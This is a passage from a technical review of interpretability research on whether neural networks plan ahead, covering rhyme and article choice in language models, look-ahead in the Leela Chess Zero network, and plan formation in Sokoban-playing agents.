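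This seems to conflict with the missing-word test, which every model passed, including Qwen3, but the two tests differ in whether the first line was available to the model. Maar and colleagues removed it, so any information about the rhyme had to come from the middle of the second line. Hanna and Ameisen kept it, so the model could still get the rhyme sound from there. If the middle words contained a weak hint of the rhyme, the missing-word test would detect it, but the hint would have little effect on a model that could use the first line.

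The middle words are therefore only a partial answer to the objection. They are evidence against a model that uses the sound only at the last word, but they are consistent with one that retrieves it a few words earlier and then works toward a phrase such as "in the night". That model would be planning, but only a few words ahead and starting partway through the line. The activations at "wing" would have supplied a sound but contained no plan.

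Even in Gemma2 9B, one of the two models that can use the newline, the rhyme seems to matter mainly towards the end of the line. Maar and colleagues identified two attention heads that read from the last word and the newline throughout the second line. In four couplets, setting only these heads' activations to their values under steering reproduced 59 to 93 per cent of the steering effect. But the heads made a significant difference only at certain tokens, most of them late in the line.

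The Haiku experiments avoid the objection, because "green" did not rhyme with anything in the first line and the model still wrote a line that led up to it. The nearest equivalent in open models is a small test by Maar and colleagues, who steered at the newline towards either "night" or "light". These words rhyme, so if a model had stored only a sound, steering should not favour one over the other. Steering changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 per cent in Gemma2 9B and 50 per cent in Gemma3 27B. The second figure suggests that the larger model can hold something more specific than a sound. However, it comes from a single prompt, and the vector for "night" may only have shifted the line towards a darker subject.

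### A stricter test for one particular word

Nainani and colleagues set a criterion that concerns one particular later token, so a stored sound would probably fail it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that, like a transcoder, rewrites activations as a small number of active features. Each feature $f$ at layer $\ell$ adds a direction $W_\ell[f]$ to the model's activations.

The first part of the criterion is future-token encoding. The researchers multiply the feature's direction by the model's unembedding matrix $U$, which turns activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The feature passes if the later token $y_m$ is among the highest scores:

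$$y_m \in \mathrm{top}_K\!\left(U\, W_\ell[f]\right).$$

The second part is precursor influence. At an earlier position $t$, the researchers subtract the feature's direction from the activation,

$$h_t^{\ell} \;\rightarrow\; h_t^{\ell} - \alpha\, W_\ell[f],$$

and let the model write the rest again. The feature passes if this changes the next token and at least one token between there and $y_m$, and if $y_m$ no longer appears. When a feature points to a later token but only has an effect just before that token, the researchers call it improvisation. They refuse to classify a case if the later token is already in the prompt or if the intervention makes the model write nonsense.

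Given the carrot couplet, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The researchers ran the test at every token of this line, and no feature passed both parts. One group of features behind "habit" represented sounds such as "et", and another represented compulsion, as in "had to grab". The features that pointed to "habit" itself had an effect only at the final step, so the model had improvised a rhyme that Haiku would probably have planned.

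The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to write a function that returns the largest number a list of digits can form, so that 1, 2 and 3 give 321. Its normal solution first sorts the list with "digits.sort()" and then joins the digits from largest to smallest. At the tab that opens the sorting line, before the model had written "digits", a feature in layer 17 of 26 already pointed to "sort".

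The researchers suppressed the features for "sort" at that point. The model then began the line with "max" instead of "digits" and wrote a different program, which returned the largest digit in the list and failed the tests. The word "sort" never appeared. The model seems to normally write "digits" because it is about to sort them.

Only a full stop separates "digits" from "sort", so this is a very short plan for a word. But the feature may represent the method as well as the word, since removing it made the model solve the problem in a different way.

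Some of the other coding cases are less convincing. In a task about tetrahedral numbers (1, 4, 10, 20 and so on), the model used the formula $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$, and the researchers trace its plan for the "2" back to the word "find" in the instruction "find the nth tetrahedral number". But a model cannot attend to later tokens, so at "find" it had no access to the words "tetrahedral number", and the feature active there could not have been a plan for this formula.

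Nainani and colleagues examined 60 tasks and identified planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. The other 36 fitted neither label. They found no clear rule for when the model planned and when it improvised. They also tested the base model, which is Gemma-2-2B before it was trained to follow instructions. It solved all 11 tasks on which the instruction-tuned model improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which that model planned. Since the base model also planned on many of these tasks, sometimes towards the wrong word, instruction tuning probably improves the choice of plan more than it creates the ability to plan.

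The test can also miss plans. The researchers looked only at features in the output of the MLP blocks, but Gemma-3-27B passes information about the rhyme through attention. When Ma and Rui patched the MLP blocks at the newline instead of the attention heads, the rhyme never changed. A 2-billion-parameter model probably has no such mechanism, but if it did, this method might not have found it.

### Plans that reach a word or two ahead

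There is much better evidence for planning over very short distances, such as choosing "a" or "an" to fit a coming noun. Here the model has no earlier rhyme to read back, and its choice is either right or wrong. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models on 458 descriptions of professions and objects. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a", the more common article. Accuracy on "an" then rose steadily with size, and among the models up to 14 billion parameters, only the largest scored above 80 per cent.

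The same happened with "is" and "are" in sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The smallest models could do the subtraction, since they gave the right number whichever verb the researchers supplied. But when they chose the verb themselves, they wrote "there are 1 dog", because they could not use the answer before they had written it. Models with 8 billion parameters or more always chose the right verb.

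The "accountant" features exert most of their influence on "an" through other features, including ones for the article itself. A direct effect might seem too simple to call planning, because a feature for any word that begins with a vowel could raise the probability of "an" in that way. Hanna and Ameisen tested for this by strengthening the planning features while holding all the model's other features fixed, so that only direct effects remained, and the intervention had much less effect.

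A second objection is that the model may treat "an accountant" as a single unit, so that the article is just the beginning of the answer. This is harder to defend in the case of "there is 1 dog left". When the researchers forced the models to use the wrong article, the best models still produced the intended noun in 30 to 40 per cent of cases, which also counts against the objection because the noun didn't depend entirely on the article.

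The results were weaker in other languages. In Spanish, where the noun decides between "el" and "la", no model got more than 60 per cent of the "la" cases right, and the researchers found few planning features. Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, as in the English "three loaves of bread", and the noun determines which measure word is correct. In ten Chinese sentences, the researchers replaced the features for one planned noun with those for another. This produced the measure word that matched the new noun in up to 52 per cent of cases.

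Maar and colleagues ran a similar test with questions and answers. They chose pairs of nouns such as "elephant" and "whale", computed a steering vector from questions about each, and added it at the end of a new question. Steering towards "whale" made that answer more common and shifted the article from "an" to "a". This happened in all 23 models, including ones much smaller than the Qwen-3 models that did badly on "an".

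The difference probably comes from the set-up. Maar and colleagues began each prompt with two worked examples, one with "a" and one with "an", while Hanna and Ameisen gave a single example chosen at random, which would usually contain "a". Maar and colleagues also counted any shift in how often a model used each article. A small model could therefore show some influence of the planned noun in Maar and colleagues' test and still write "a" every time in Hanna and Ameisen's.

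The researchers also asked Gemma3 27B, "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" When they steered the model towards "1" at the question mark, it began its answer with "is" 93 per cent of the time and gave the number as "1" 58 per cent of the time. When they wrote "is" for the model instead of steering it, it never said "1", so the steering must have changed more than the verb.

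Across all the test questions, the evidence was weaker. The answer changed from 3 to 1 in only 9 per cent of cases. It never changed from 1 to 3, although the verb changed in 53 per cent of cases in that direction. A vector that changes the verb but not the answer looks more like a representation of grammatical number than of a planned answer.

Plans that cover a whole phrase exist in Qwen-3 but are rare. In a minority of its couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features for a particular rhyme word that were active before the model reached it, such as one for "night" before the phrase "in the night". They then strengthened such features while the models continued sentences from children's stories. One model wrote that a girl saw "a cat in the night", where it would otherwise have written that she saw a cat and followed it. Steering towards "dream" produced "a recurring dream". The output contained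 the chosen word, made sense and had adapted to fit the word in at most 10 per cent of cases, a rate reached by the 14-billion-parameter model.

How far ahead a model plans therefore depends a good deal on its size and the task, and the largest Qwen-3 model in these experiments is small by current standards. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan bit by bit, starting with the kinds of planning that reduce the training loss most. Almost every sentence requires choosing an article before a noun, but few texts require planning a line of verse around its rhyme. That would explain why a model could plan for "accountant" when choosing the article before it, but not plan ahead for the rhyme "habit". It would also fit the results for Haiku if that model is much larger, though Anthropic has not published its size.

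### Continuations the model does not choose

In most of these experiments, the researchers looked for one planned outcome. A model that compared options would also need to hold information about some that it didn't choose. *Internal Planning in Language Models* tests for this with small transformers trained to find a path from a start to a goal in a network of numbered points. Each puzzle has two correct routes and one decoy. Apart from any shared endpoints, the routes have no points in common, so information about one isn't automatically information about another.

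The researchers used another network to compress everything the model had computed before its first output into one of a limited set of codes, and did the same for each route. They then measured the mutual information between the codes, which is the amount that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

With ordinary training, the models held more information about the unused correct route than about the decoy, especially on short puzzles. The researchers also trained models to predict several tokens at once. These models solved 85 per cent of the long puzzles, against 60 per cent for models with ordinary training, and had a higher ratio of information about the unused route to information about the decoy (1.82 against 1.45). On the short puzzles, the models with ordinary training had both the higher accuracy and the higher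 ratio. Models that solve more puzzles seem to retain more information about the unused route, but four averages are weak evidence.

A model could get this result without comparing the two routes. On the short puzzles, the computation before the first output contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, as if the model had started from the goal and worked backwards. A model working this way would represent points on both correct routes, because both lead to the goal, and would be less likely to represent the decoy. It could then follow either route without assessing which was better, and the puzzle doesn't require that assessment because both routes are equally correct.

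The study also has no intervention, so it can't show that information about the unused route affects what the model does. Nainani and colleagues report one case with an intervention, on the tetrahedral numbers. The base version of Gemma-2-2B had features that pointed to the "2" of the correct formula and others that pointed to a minus sign, and it wrote a wrong formula containing a minus sign. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the model wrote the correct formula, so both continuations had been available. As with "rabbit" and "habit" in Haiku, the researchers found nothing that tracked which candidate was better. If the base model did estimate this, its estimate favoured the wrong formula.

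## How a chess network uses moves it has not yet played

Plans are easier to look for in chess than in verse, because many chess positions have only one winning line and a strong engine can find it. Researchers then know which future moves to look for inside a network. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for these moves in Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs. They found that its network represents a move it would play later in the winning line, and that its choice of the current move depends on this representation.

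Researchers disagree about how the network uses future moves. It may work through the sequence of moves much as a player does, or it may recognise patterns that span several moves. The experiments on rhyme also did not settle whether a model weighs candidates against each other. Chess is better suited to testing this because an engine can measure how much stronger one move is than another.

### The network without the search

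Leela Chess Zero (Leela) normally plays using Monte Carlo tree search, code written by people that builds a tree of possible continuations with a neural network as its guide. One part of the network, the policy head, gives each legal move a probability, which helps determine where the search looks first. Another part, the value head, estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss in each position the search reaches. The search visits promising moves more often, and the engine plays the move with the most visits.

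The full engine uses search, but Jenner and colleagues removed the search code and studied only the policy network, which receives one position and runs once for each move. Any look-ahead in this set-up must therefore happen inside the network.

The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about the size of the small GPT-2. Where a language model has one position per token, Leela has one per square of the board, 64 in all, and every square can read from every other. The score for a move depends on the final activations at only two squares, the one the piece leaves ($s$) and the one it lands on ($t$):

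$$z_{s \to t} = a_s \cdot b_t .$$

The vectors $a_s$ and $b_t$ come from the activations at squares $s$ and $t$, and the network converts the scores of all legal moves into probabilities. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about future moves on the squares involved in those moves.

The network plays well without search. A bot that uses only a Leela policy network has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far higher than most amateurs' ratings. But such ratings depend heavily on the opponents. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) say in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that networks of this kind play at up to human master strength. They avoid the word "grandmaster" because the evidence comes from online blitz games and matches between engines.

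### One puzzle in detail

In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, giving check. Black's only reply is to capture the knight with the pawn from h7. This opens the h-file, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4 and delivers checkmate. Jenner and colleagues count a move by either side as one move, so the knight move is the first, the capture the second and the rook move the third. Giving up the knight makes sense only if the rook can then reach h4.

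The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and looked for ones that were hard to solve at a glance. They dropped a puzzle if a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, gave any of the winning side's moves a probability above 10 per cent. They also required Leela to give each of those moves at least 50 per cent, and the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious. This left about 22,500 puzzles. In 83 per cent of them, the first two moves land on the same square, as they do on g6, usually because one side sacrifices a piece and the other takes it.

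For activation patching, the researchers needed a second version of each position in which the winning move no longer worked. They made a single small change, such as adding a pawn, and kept only changes that greatly lowered Leela's probability for the winning move but hardly affected the weaker network. In the example, the change was on h6, which lies between h4 and the black king. They then copied the activations of one square at one layer from the altered position into the original. (Leela normally reads the preceding positions too, but the researchers had fine-tuned it to do without them.)

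The researchers measured the effect of patching in log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the winning move. In the early layers, only patching the altered square had a large effect. In the last layers, patching the square of the first move did, as expected from the way the network computes its scores. In between, patching the square of the third move had a marked effect. At layer 10 it lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. As a control, the largest effect in each puzzle from any of the other 61 squares averaged only 0.55.

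The network computes the knight move's score partly from g6, so information about h4 has to reach g6 to affect that move. When the researchers patched the attention heads one at a time, a head in layer 12, which they call L12H12, had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8 per cent of the puzzles, its strongest connection carried information from the third move's square to the first move's square.

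The researchers then set that connection, one of about 1.5 million such connections in the network, to zero. In more than 10 per cent of puzzles, this lowered the log odds by over 1.5, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50 per cent to 18 per cent, though in most puzzles the effect was smaller. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections all at once had a much smaller effect.

Other heads seem to compute what a piece could do after it moves. Of the network's 360 heads, the researchers found 22 whose attention follows the moves of a knight, 27 a bishop and 29 a rook. To test the rook heads on a future move to h4, one would block them from carrying information from h4 to any square except the one the rook comes from. The network could then still represent the move but not what the rook would attack from h4.

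The test used puzzles whose solutions continue past the third move, so that this move had further consequences to work out. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other kinds of pieces, or blocking a random square, made little difference.

Finally, the researchers trained a probe to find the square of the third move. Its form copies the way L12H12 compares two squares:

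$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \mathrm{softmax}_y\!\left(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V\, h_{t_1} + c\right).$$

Here $h_y$ is the activation at square $y$, $t_1$ and $t_3$ are the squares where the first and third moves land, and $U$, $V$ and $c$ are learned in training. On new puzzles, the probe was right 92 per cent of the time when applied after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15 per cent on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself.

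In these puzzles, there is good evidence that the network represents a later move and that this representation affects the move it plays now. The evidence is weaker in one respect than that from Claude 3.5 Haiku, where researchers could insert "green" and get a line that led up to it. The chess team had no experiment in which adding a vector made the network prepare for a different future move. Jenner told Filan, in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, that removing the direction found by a probe often harmed the network's play, but that random changes to the activations did similar harm.

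The effects are also uneven. Jenner told Filan that some puzzles showed none, even after the filtering. The filtering kept only 2.5 per cent of the original puzzles, and Jenner said the mechanisms are much less common in random positions.

### Longer lines and second choices

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended these experiments to solutions of five moves and seven moves (four by the player and three replies). In most types of five-move puzzle, patching the square of the fifth move had a noticeable effect. The seventh move seems to be close to the limit of the network's look-ahead, since patching its square did little and a probe predicted the move only slightly better from this network than from one with random weights.

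Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The head L12H12 mattered most when two consecutive moves land on the same square and the next lands elsewhere, as in the knight sacrifice. It responded to this pattern in moves three to five as well as in moves one to three, which suggests that one mechanism works at several distances. When the first three moves all land on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. Another head, L12H17, was more important in lines that do not end in checkmate.

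The opponent's moves are harder to interpret. Probes could read them from the activations, but patching their squares had little direct effect in either study. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles. They also point out that hiding the opponent's best defence would not make the first move look any worse, so patching might miss this information even if the network used it.

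Cruz also tested positions where the network split its probability mainly between two lines. The network had to assign at least 30 per cent to each line's first move and at least 70 per cent to each later move. Neither line could be longer than three moves, the correct one could not end in checkmate, and the first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares. Of about four million Lichess puzzles, 609 qualified.

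When Cruz patched the square of the first move in one line, the network became more likely to play the other line. Patching the square of the third move often had the same effect. The network had therefore computed something about how both lines continue, including the one it would not play. Cruz concludes that the network considers several sequences of moves at once.

### Whether the network compares the lines

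As with "rabbit" and "habit" in Haiku, weakening one line would favour the other even if the network never compared them. The network computes the probability of move $A$ from the scores of all legal moves:

$$p_A = \frac{e^{z_A}}{\sum_m e^{z_m}} .$$

Lowering the score of $B$ therefore raises the probability of $A$. Cruz's result shows only that information about the third move in line $B$ supports the first move in that line.

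Other results suggest that the network mostly processes the lines separately. Cruz found that L12H12 carried information from the third move to the first within each line, with little exchange between the two lines. The exception was a few handmade positions with two different mates, where some attention crossed from one line to the other.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied this more systematically in BT4, a newer Leela network. They split both its attention and its MLP blocks into features, then removed features one at a time to find the hundred that mattered most for each of the network's top two moves. On average, the two sets overlapped by only 7.05 per cent, though this was well above the 0.17 per cent expected for random sets. In positions where one move ranked clearly first, removing a feature changed later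 features for the same move by 67.1 per cent on average, but those for the other move by only 1.8 per cent.

Scores formed in this way can favour the wrong move. In one position from the same study, White can checkmate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8 per cent and preferred a pawn capture on g7, with 35.8 per cent. When Lin and colleagues removed the feature for White's own pawn on g2, which has no part in the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 90.6 per cent. They think the network had put too much weight on defence.

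Even the shallowest search would have found the mating move, because it would have reached the end of the game. BT4 did represent relevant facts about the mate, such as which squares the black rook defends. When the researchers made it represent h7 as one of those squares, the probability it gave the mating move fell to about 9 per cent. But the network did not choose by comparing the results of the moves, since it would then have clearly preferred checkmate.

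One small experiment points the other way. Jenner described to Filan a few puzzles in which two first moves both led to checkmate. When the team interfered with one move, the network still rated the position as winning, and the rating fell only when they interfered with both. One would expect this if the network took the better of two values, $V = \max(V_A, V_B)$, as a search does. But a network that only detected whether any mate was available would behave the same way. The team also tried the experiment only briefly, on puzzles they had set up themselves, and never published it.

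The published experiments show that the network represents two lines side by side, with scores that compete at the end, but they don't show where the scores come from. The network might follow each line to its end and evaluate the position there, or it might recognise features of the board that usually go with a good move.

### Look-ahead or pattern recognition

In a forum post with the same title as the paper, Jenner (2024) claims only look-ahead, not search, because Leela could follow one promising line and fall back on a safe move if that line failed. Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares several lines, but considers the evidence anecdotal.

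A reader of the post objected that even the term "look-ahead" may be too strong. The network might first learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the black king is on h8, another white piece covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. It would then learn exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the check, or a black knight on g2 that guards h4. The reader called this multi-move pattern recognition. A network that worked this way would also need information about h4, so patching that square would harm its play just as much.

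The two mechanisms should lead to different moves in unfamiliar positions. Suppose that no game in training had included a bishop that could block the check. A network that worked through the moves could still find the block, while one that relied on the learned pattern would give up its knight for nothing.

Jenner replied that specific rules and general algorithms lie on a continuum. A rule about a rook on h4 might extend to h3, then to other files, then to every mate with a rook, and eventually become something like a general algorithm. Jenner would put Leela somewhere in the middle, partly because heads such as L12H12 function similarly in many different positions.

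In September 2024 the same reader published a test that used the value head. If the network chooses a move because it has found a forced mate, the value head should also predict a win. The reader collected problems composed for a German chess association, which resemble ordinary games less than the Lichess puzzles do. Of these, 1,895 had normal rules and only one winning move.

The network found the first move in slightly more than half of the problems. It solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, although a person who had to calculate them would find the longer ones harder. The value head gave an average winning chance of about 40 per cent when the network found the first move, however long the mate was, and about 30 per cent when it missed the move. If White was far behind in material, the predicted chance fell to almost zero, even when the network had chosen the winning move.

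This is good evidence that the network didn't calculate most of these mates to the end, but weaker evidence about the puzzles in the original study. Jenner replied that in problems this hard the network may often get the first move right because it is a natural one to try, and that the original study had tried to exclude such cases by using the weaker network as a filter. The reader accepted that the results would also fit a mixture of pattern recognition and occasional look-ahead. Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and that most of the parameters probably store knowledge and patterns. By the end, they disagreed more about whether there is a clear line between pattern recognition and look-ahead than about the network itself.

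Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, directly tested a different network on unfamiliar positions. They trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the best move according to Stockfish, a conventional engine that searches. They removed from the training data every position that can arise only after a pawn has become another piece, such as one with three white queens. All the network's moves were legal on ordinary positions, and 97.2 per cent were legal on positions with extra pieces. But it chose Stockfish's top move in only 30 per cent of positions with extra pieces, compared with 56 per cent of ordinary ones.

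On extreme boards with up to 15 white knights, 90 per cent of the network's moves were still legal, but only 2 per cent matched Stockfish's first choice. The second figure probably understates how well it played, since many moves may win on such a board. On puzzles with unfamiliar combinations of pieces, the network found the best move 67.7 per cent of the time, against 70.5 per cent on familiar puzzles. This is better than one would expect from memorised positions, but a search would not depend on having seen similar boards. The results fit Jenner's idea of a range better than they fit either extreme.

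### Solutions that later layers override

Even when Leela does look ahead, the result does not always determine its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They did this by switching off the later layers, apart from their normalisation steps, and sending the activations straight to the policy head. In the internal tournament, the moves from the last layers were by far the strongest, with a rating that rose from 1117 after layer 11 to 2268 for the whole network. (The researchers count layers from zero here.)

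In one mate-in-two position that starts with a knight sacrifice on g3, the preferred move changed several times across the network's layers. The network first favoured queen moves, then captures, then checks by layer 9 and a quiet rook move at layer 12. It settled on the sacrifice only in its final output. Its successive preferences were increasingly sophisticated, but each replaced the last, whereas a player who searched would usually keep the good moves she had found and drop the bad ones.

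In some puzzles, a middle layer favours the correct move but the final output does not. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of them, along with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. About 46 per cent of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate, and roughly half of those are mates in two.

They then repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles to check whether look-ahead had failed. It had worked, even though the network played a different move. The square of the third move still had an unusually large effect, and L12H12 still carried information from it. In one mate in two, the network gave the correct move a probability of only 5.8 per cent, and cutting the single connection in L12H12 lowered this to 1.0 per cent. A probe could read the third move in up to 79 per cent of the forgotten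 puzzles, compared with 90 per cent of the solved ones.

The correct move was usually a forcing one. About 87 per cent of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68 per cent of cases the network chose a quiet move instead. The researchers suspected that the late layers favour safety, so they measured how much each layer's choices improved things like the safety of the king:

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m .$$

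Here $\Delta c_m$ is how much move $m$ changes the quantity, and $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability layer $\ell$ assigns to that move. Later layers put more weight on the player's own safety.

To test whether this caused the errors, they steered layer 13 so that the network put less emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 that it had missed before and missed 129 that it had solved. Steering in random directions helped much less. The steered network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so steering did more than bring back answers the network had already found. Part of the gain may come from making the network more aggressive, since aggressive moves are often right in puzzles.

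A preference for safety is probably useful in ordinary games, because most sacrifices are bad. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a Leela network further on puzzles alone, it became much better at puzzles but lost roughly 260 rating points in play. However, a network with this preference chooses moves partly by a general tendency to avoid sacrifices, whereas a search would examine what each particular sacrifice leads to.

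In 97.0 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value head rated the position after the correct move better than the position after the move the network chose. The researchers got these ratings by playing each move and running the network again. The network's weights held the knowledge needed to compare the moves, but it didn't compare them well enough in a single pass to choose the right one.

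### How training puts the results of search into a network

A network can learn to rank moves without comparing their outcomes itself. During training, a search can compare the outcomes, and the network learns to predict the search's result from the position alone. Researchers call this amortised planning or distillation, because the search happens before play and the network reuses its results.

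For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind took ten million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish evaluate every legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning after a given move. A single copy of Stockfish would have needed about 24 years to produce them. The researchers then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates.

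The network received a position $s$ and a move $a$, and gave a probability $P$ for each of 128 ranges of winning chances. To choose a move, a short program ran it once for every legal move and picked the one with the highest expected value:

$$\hat{a}(s) = \arg\max_a \sum_{k=1}^{128} z_k\, P(z_k \mid s, a),$$

where $z_k$ is the winning chance in range $k$. This system does compare alternatives by value, but the comparison takes place in the program around the network. The network itself judges one move at a time.

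The network's blitz rating was 2895 against people on Lichess and 2299 against other programs, and it solved 95.4 per cent of a set of 10,000 puzzles. It can't have memorised the solutions, because only 1.33 per cent of the starting positions were in the training data. Stockfish with the same 50 milliseconds per move solved 99.8 per cent, so the network had learned a good but incomplete approximation of what the search finds.

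Leela learned in a similar way, from its own engine's searches instead of Stockfish's. For each position in the training games, the policy network's target is the share of visits that each move received from the search. If $N(s,a)$ is the number of visits to move $a$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_a \frac{N(s,a)}{\sum_b N(s,b)}\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the network gives the move. In the knight puzzle, a search would soon find the mate and spend nearly all its visits on the sacrifice. Training on many such positions adjusts the weights until the network gives similar sacrifices a high probability straight away. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied had learned from the searches of an earlier Leela model.

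The loss rewards the right answer, however the network arrives at it. A network can predict what a search will prefer by looking ahead internally or by drawing on a large stock of patterns, and the experiments suggest that Leela does both. A high score for a move is therefore a poor guide to how the network produced that score, even if it accurately reflects the move's merit.

When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1 per cent of its visits on average. Training on these positions would therefore have given the network the right target, which makes a fault in the training goal a less likely explanation for the forgetting. Such positions are rare and probably never came up in training, so the network applied what works in more common ones.

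Ruoss and colleagues compared three ways of using Leela and AlphaZero, the earlier DeepMind program on which Leela's design is based. The first plays the move the policy network rates most probable. The second runs the value network on the position after each legal move and plays the move that leads to the best position, which is a search one move deep. The third uses Monte Carlo tree search with 400 simulated continuations.

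| How the program chooses | Leela's rating | Puzzles Leela solves | AlphaZero's rating | Puzzles AlphaZero solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy network alone | 2292 | 88.6% | 1777 | 56.1% |
| Value network on each next position | 2418 | 95.9% | 1992 | 82.0% |
| Tree search, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% | 2470 | 95.6% |

Looking at each next position helps both programs, especially AlphaZero, and a deeper search helps more. Looking ahead should add little if the policy network already made a full comparison internally, so any comparison it makes is much less thorough than the search that trained it.

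Miłosz and colleagues also point out that imitating a search differs from learning to play without one, because a move can be good for a player who will search again next turn and bad for one who won't. They therefore let a Leela network play against itself without search and trained it on the results, with a penalty for abandoning moves that the original network had rated highly. Puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent, and playing strength stayed the same or improved slightly. When the original network failed a puzzle, the correct move was its second choice 71 per cent of the time, and most of the failures that further training fixed were near misses like these.

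The evaluation these chess networks learned in training includes an estimate of how good a move is, whereas the experiments on rhyme found no such estimate. Leela's scores estimate how strongly a search would favour each move, and the DeepMind network predicts the chance of winning. Whether producing such an estimate counts as deliberation is a separate question.

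## How Sokoban agents form and revise plans

Leela's policy network runs once per move, so it has little opportunity to form a plan, find a fault in it and try another. A network that carries its activations over from one move to the next could build a plan in stages. Researchers have found that such networks, when they play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes around a small grid, extend their plans over successive updates and drop routes that turn out to be blocked.

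### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, the player moves up, down, left or right and has to get every box onto a target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and a single wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The standard levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets on an 8-by-8 playing area.

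Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, asked whether a network could learn to plan in such games without anyone building a planner into it. Their best all-round network has three layers and runs through all three of them three times before each move. Each of these rounds is a tick. If $s_{t-1}$ is the network's internal state after the previous move, $i_t$ is the encoded picture of the board and $f$ is one tick, then

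$$s_t = f(f(f(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t).$$

The network's internal state has the same layout as the board. Each layer holds 32 numbers for every square and updates them mainly from the numbers at that square and its neighbours. These numbers carry over from one move to the next, so the network keeps what it has already computed.

The network learned from reward alone, with no built-in model of the rules and no program for searching through moves. It received 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for getting a box onto a target and −1 for taking one off, with a small penalty for every step. After a billion steps of training it solved 99 per cent of new levels, while a design with a built-in component for simulating future moves solved 84 per cent.

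Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. A planner should cope with new situations, learn from limited data and do better when it has more time. To test whether more time helped, they blocked the network's first few moves so that it could keep updating its internal state while the board stayed the same. This improved its results on harder levels by about 5 per cent. But a network with many learned shortcuts might also behave like this, so later researchers studied the computations inside the network.

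### Reading the plan from the activations

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network of the same design and used probes to look for its plans. They guessed that it would store a plan as two concepts for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each concept can take the value up, down, left, right or never.

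Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for one square. The researchers scored the probes by F1, which is 1 for a perfect probe and falls with both false alarms and misses. For box pushes, probes on the middle layer scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each direction. Probes given only the board's contents at that square scored 0 for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth. Giving the middle-layer probes the numbers for neighbouring squares as well improved their scores very little, so the network seems to store each piece of the plan at the square it concerns.

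The researchers drew the probes' readings as arrows on the board to see how the plans formed. Routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they met, and several routes could grow at once. Most planning programs in reinforcement learning search only forward.

Some of the arrows later disappeared. In one handmade level, the network first planned to push a box down a corridor to a nearby target, but the box would have blocked the player's way to another box. Within the first six ticks, the network replaced this route with a longer one that avoided the corridor. In other levels, it planned to push two boxes to the same target, then found a different target for one of them.

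Bush and colleagues also changed some levels during play. When they put a wall across a planned route, the network found another way in all five examples they show. When they removed a wall and opened a shortcut, it switched to the shortcut in three examples and kept the old route in two. They suggest that it may treat some routes as complete and stop searching for better ones. These are selected examples from handmade levels, so they show that the network can revise a plan but not how often it does.

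### Writing a plan into the activations

To test whether the plan controls what the network does, Bush and colleagues steered the network toward a different plan. At a chosen square, they added the vector that a probe had learned for a value such as "down" or "never".

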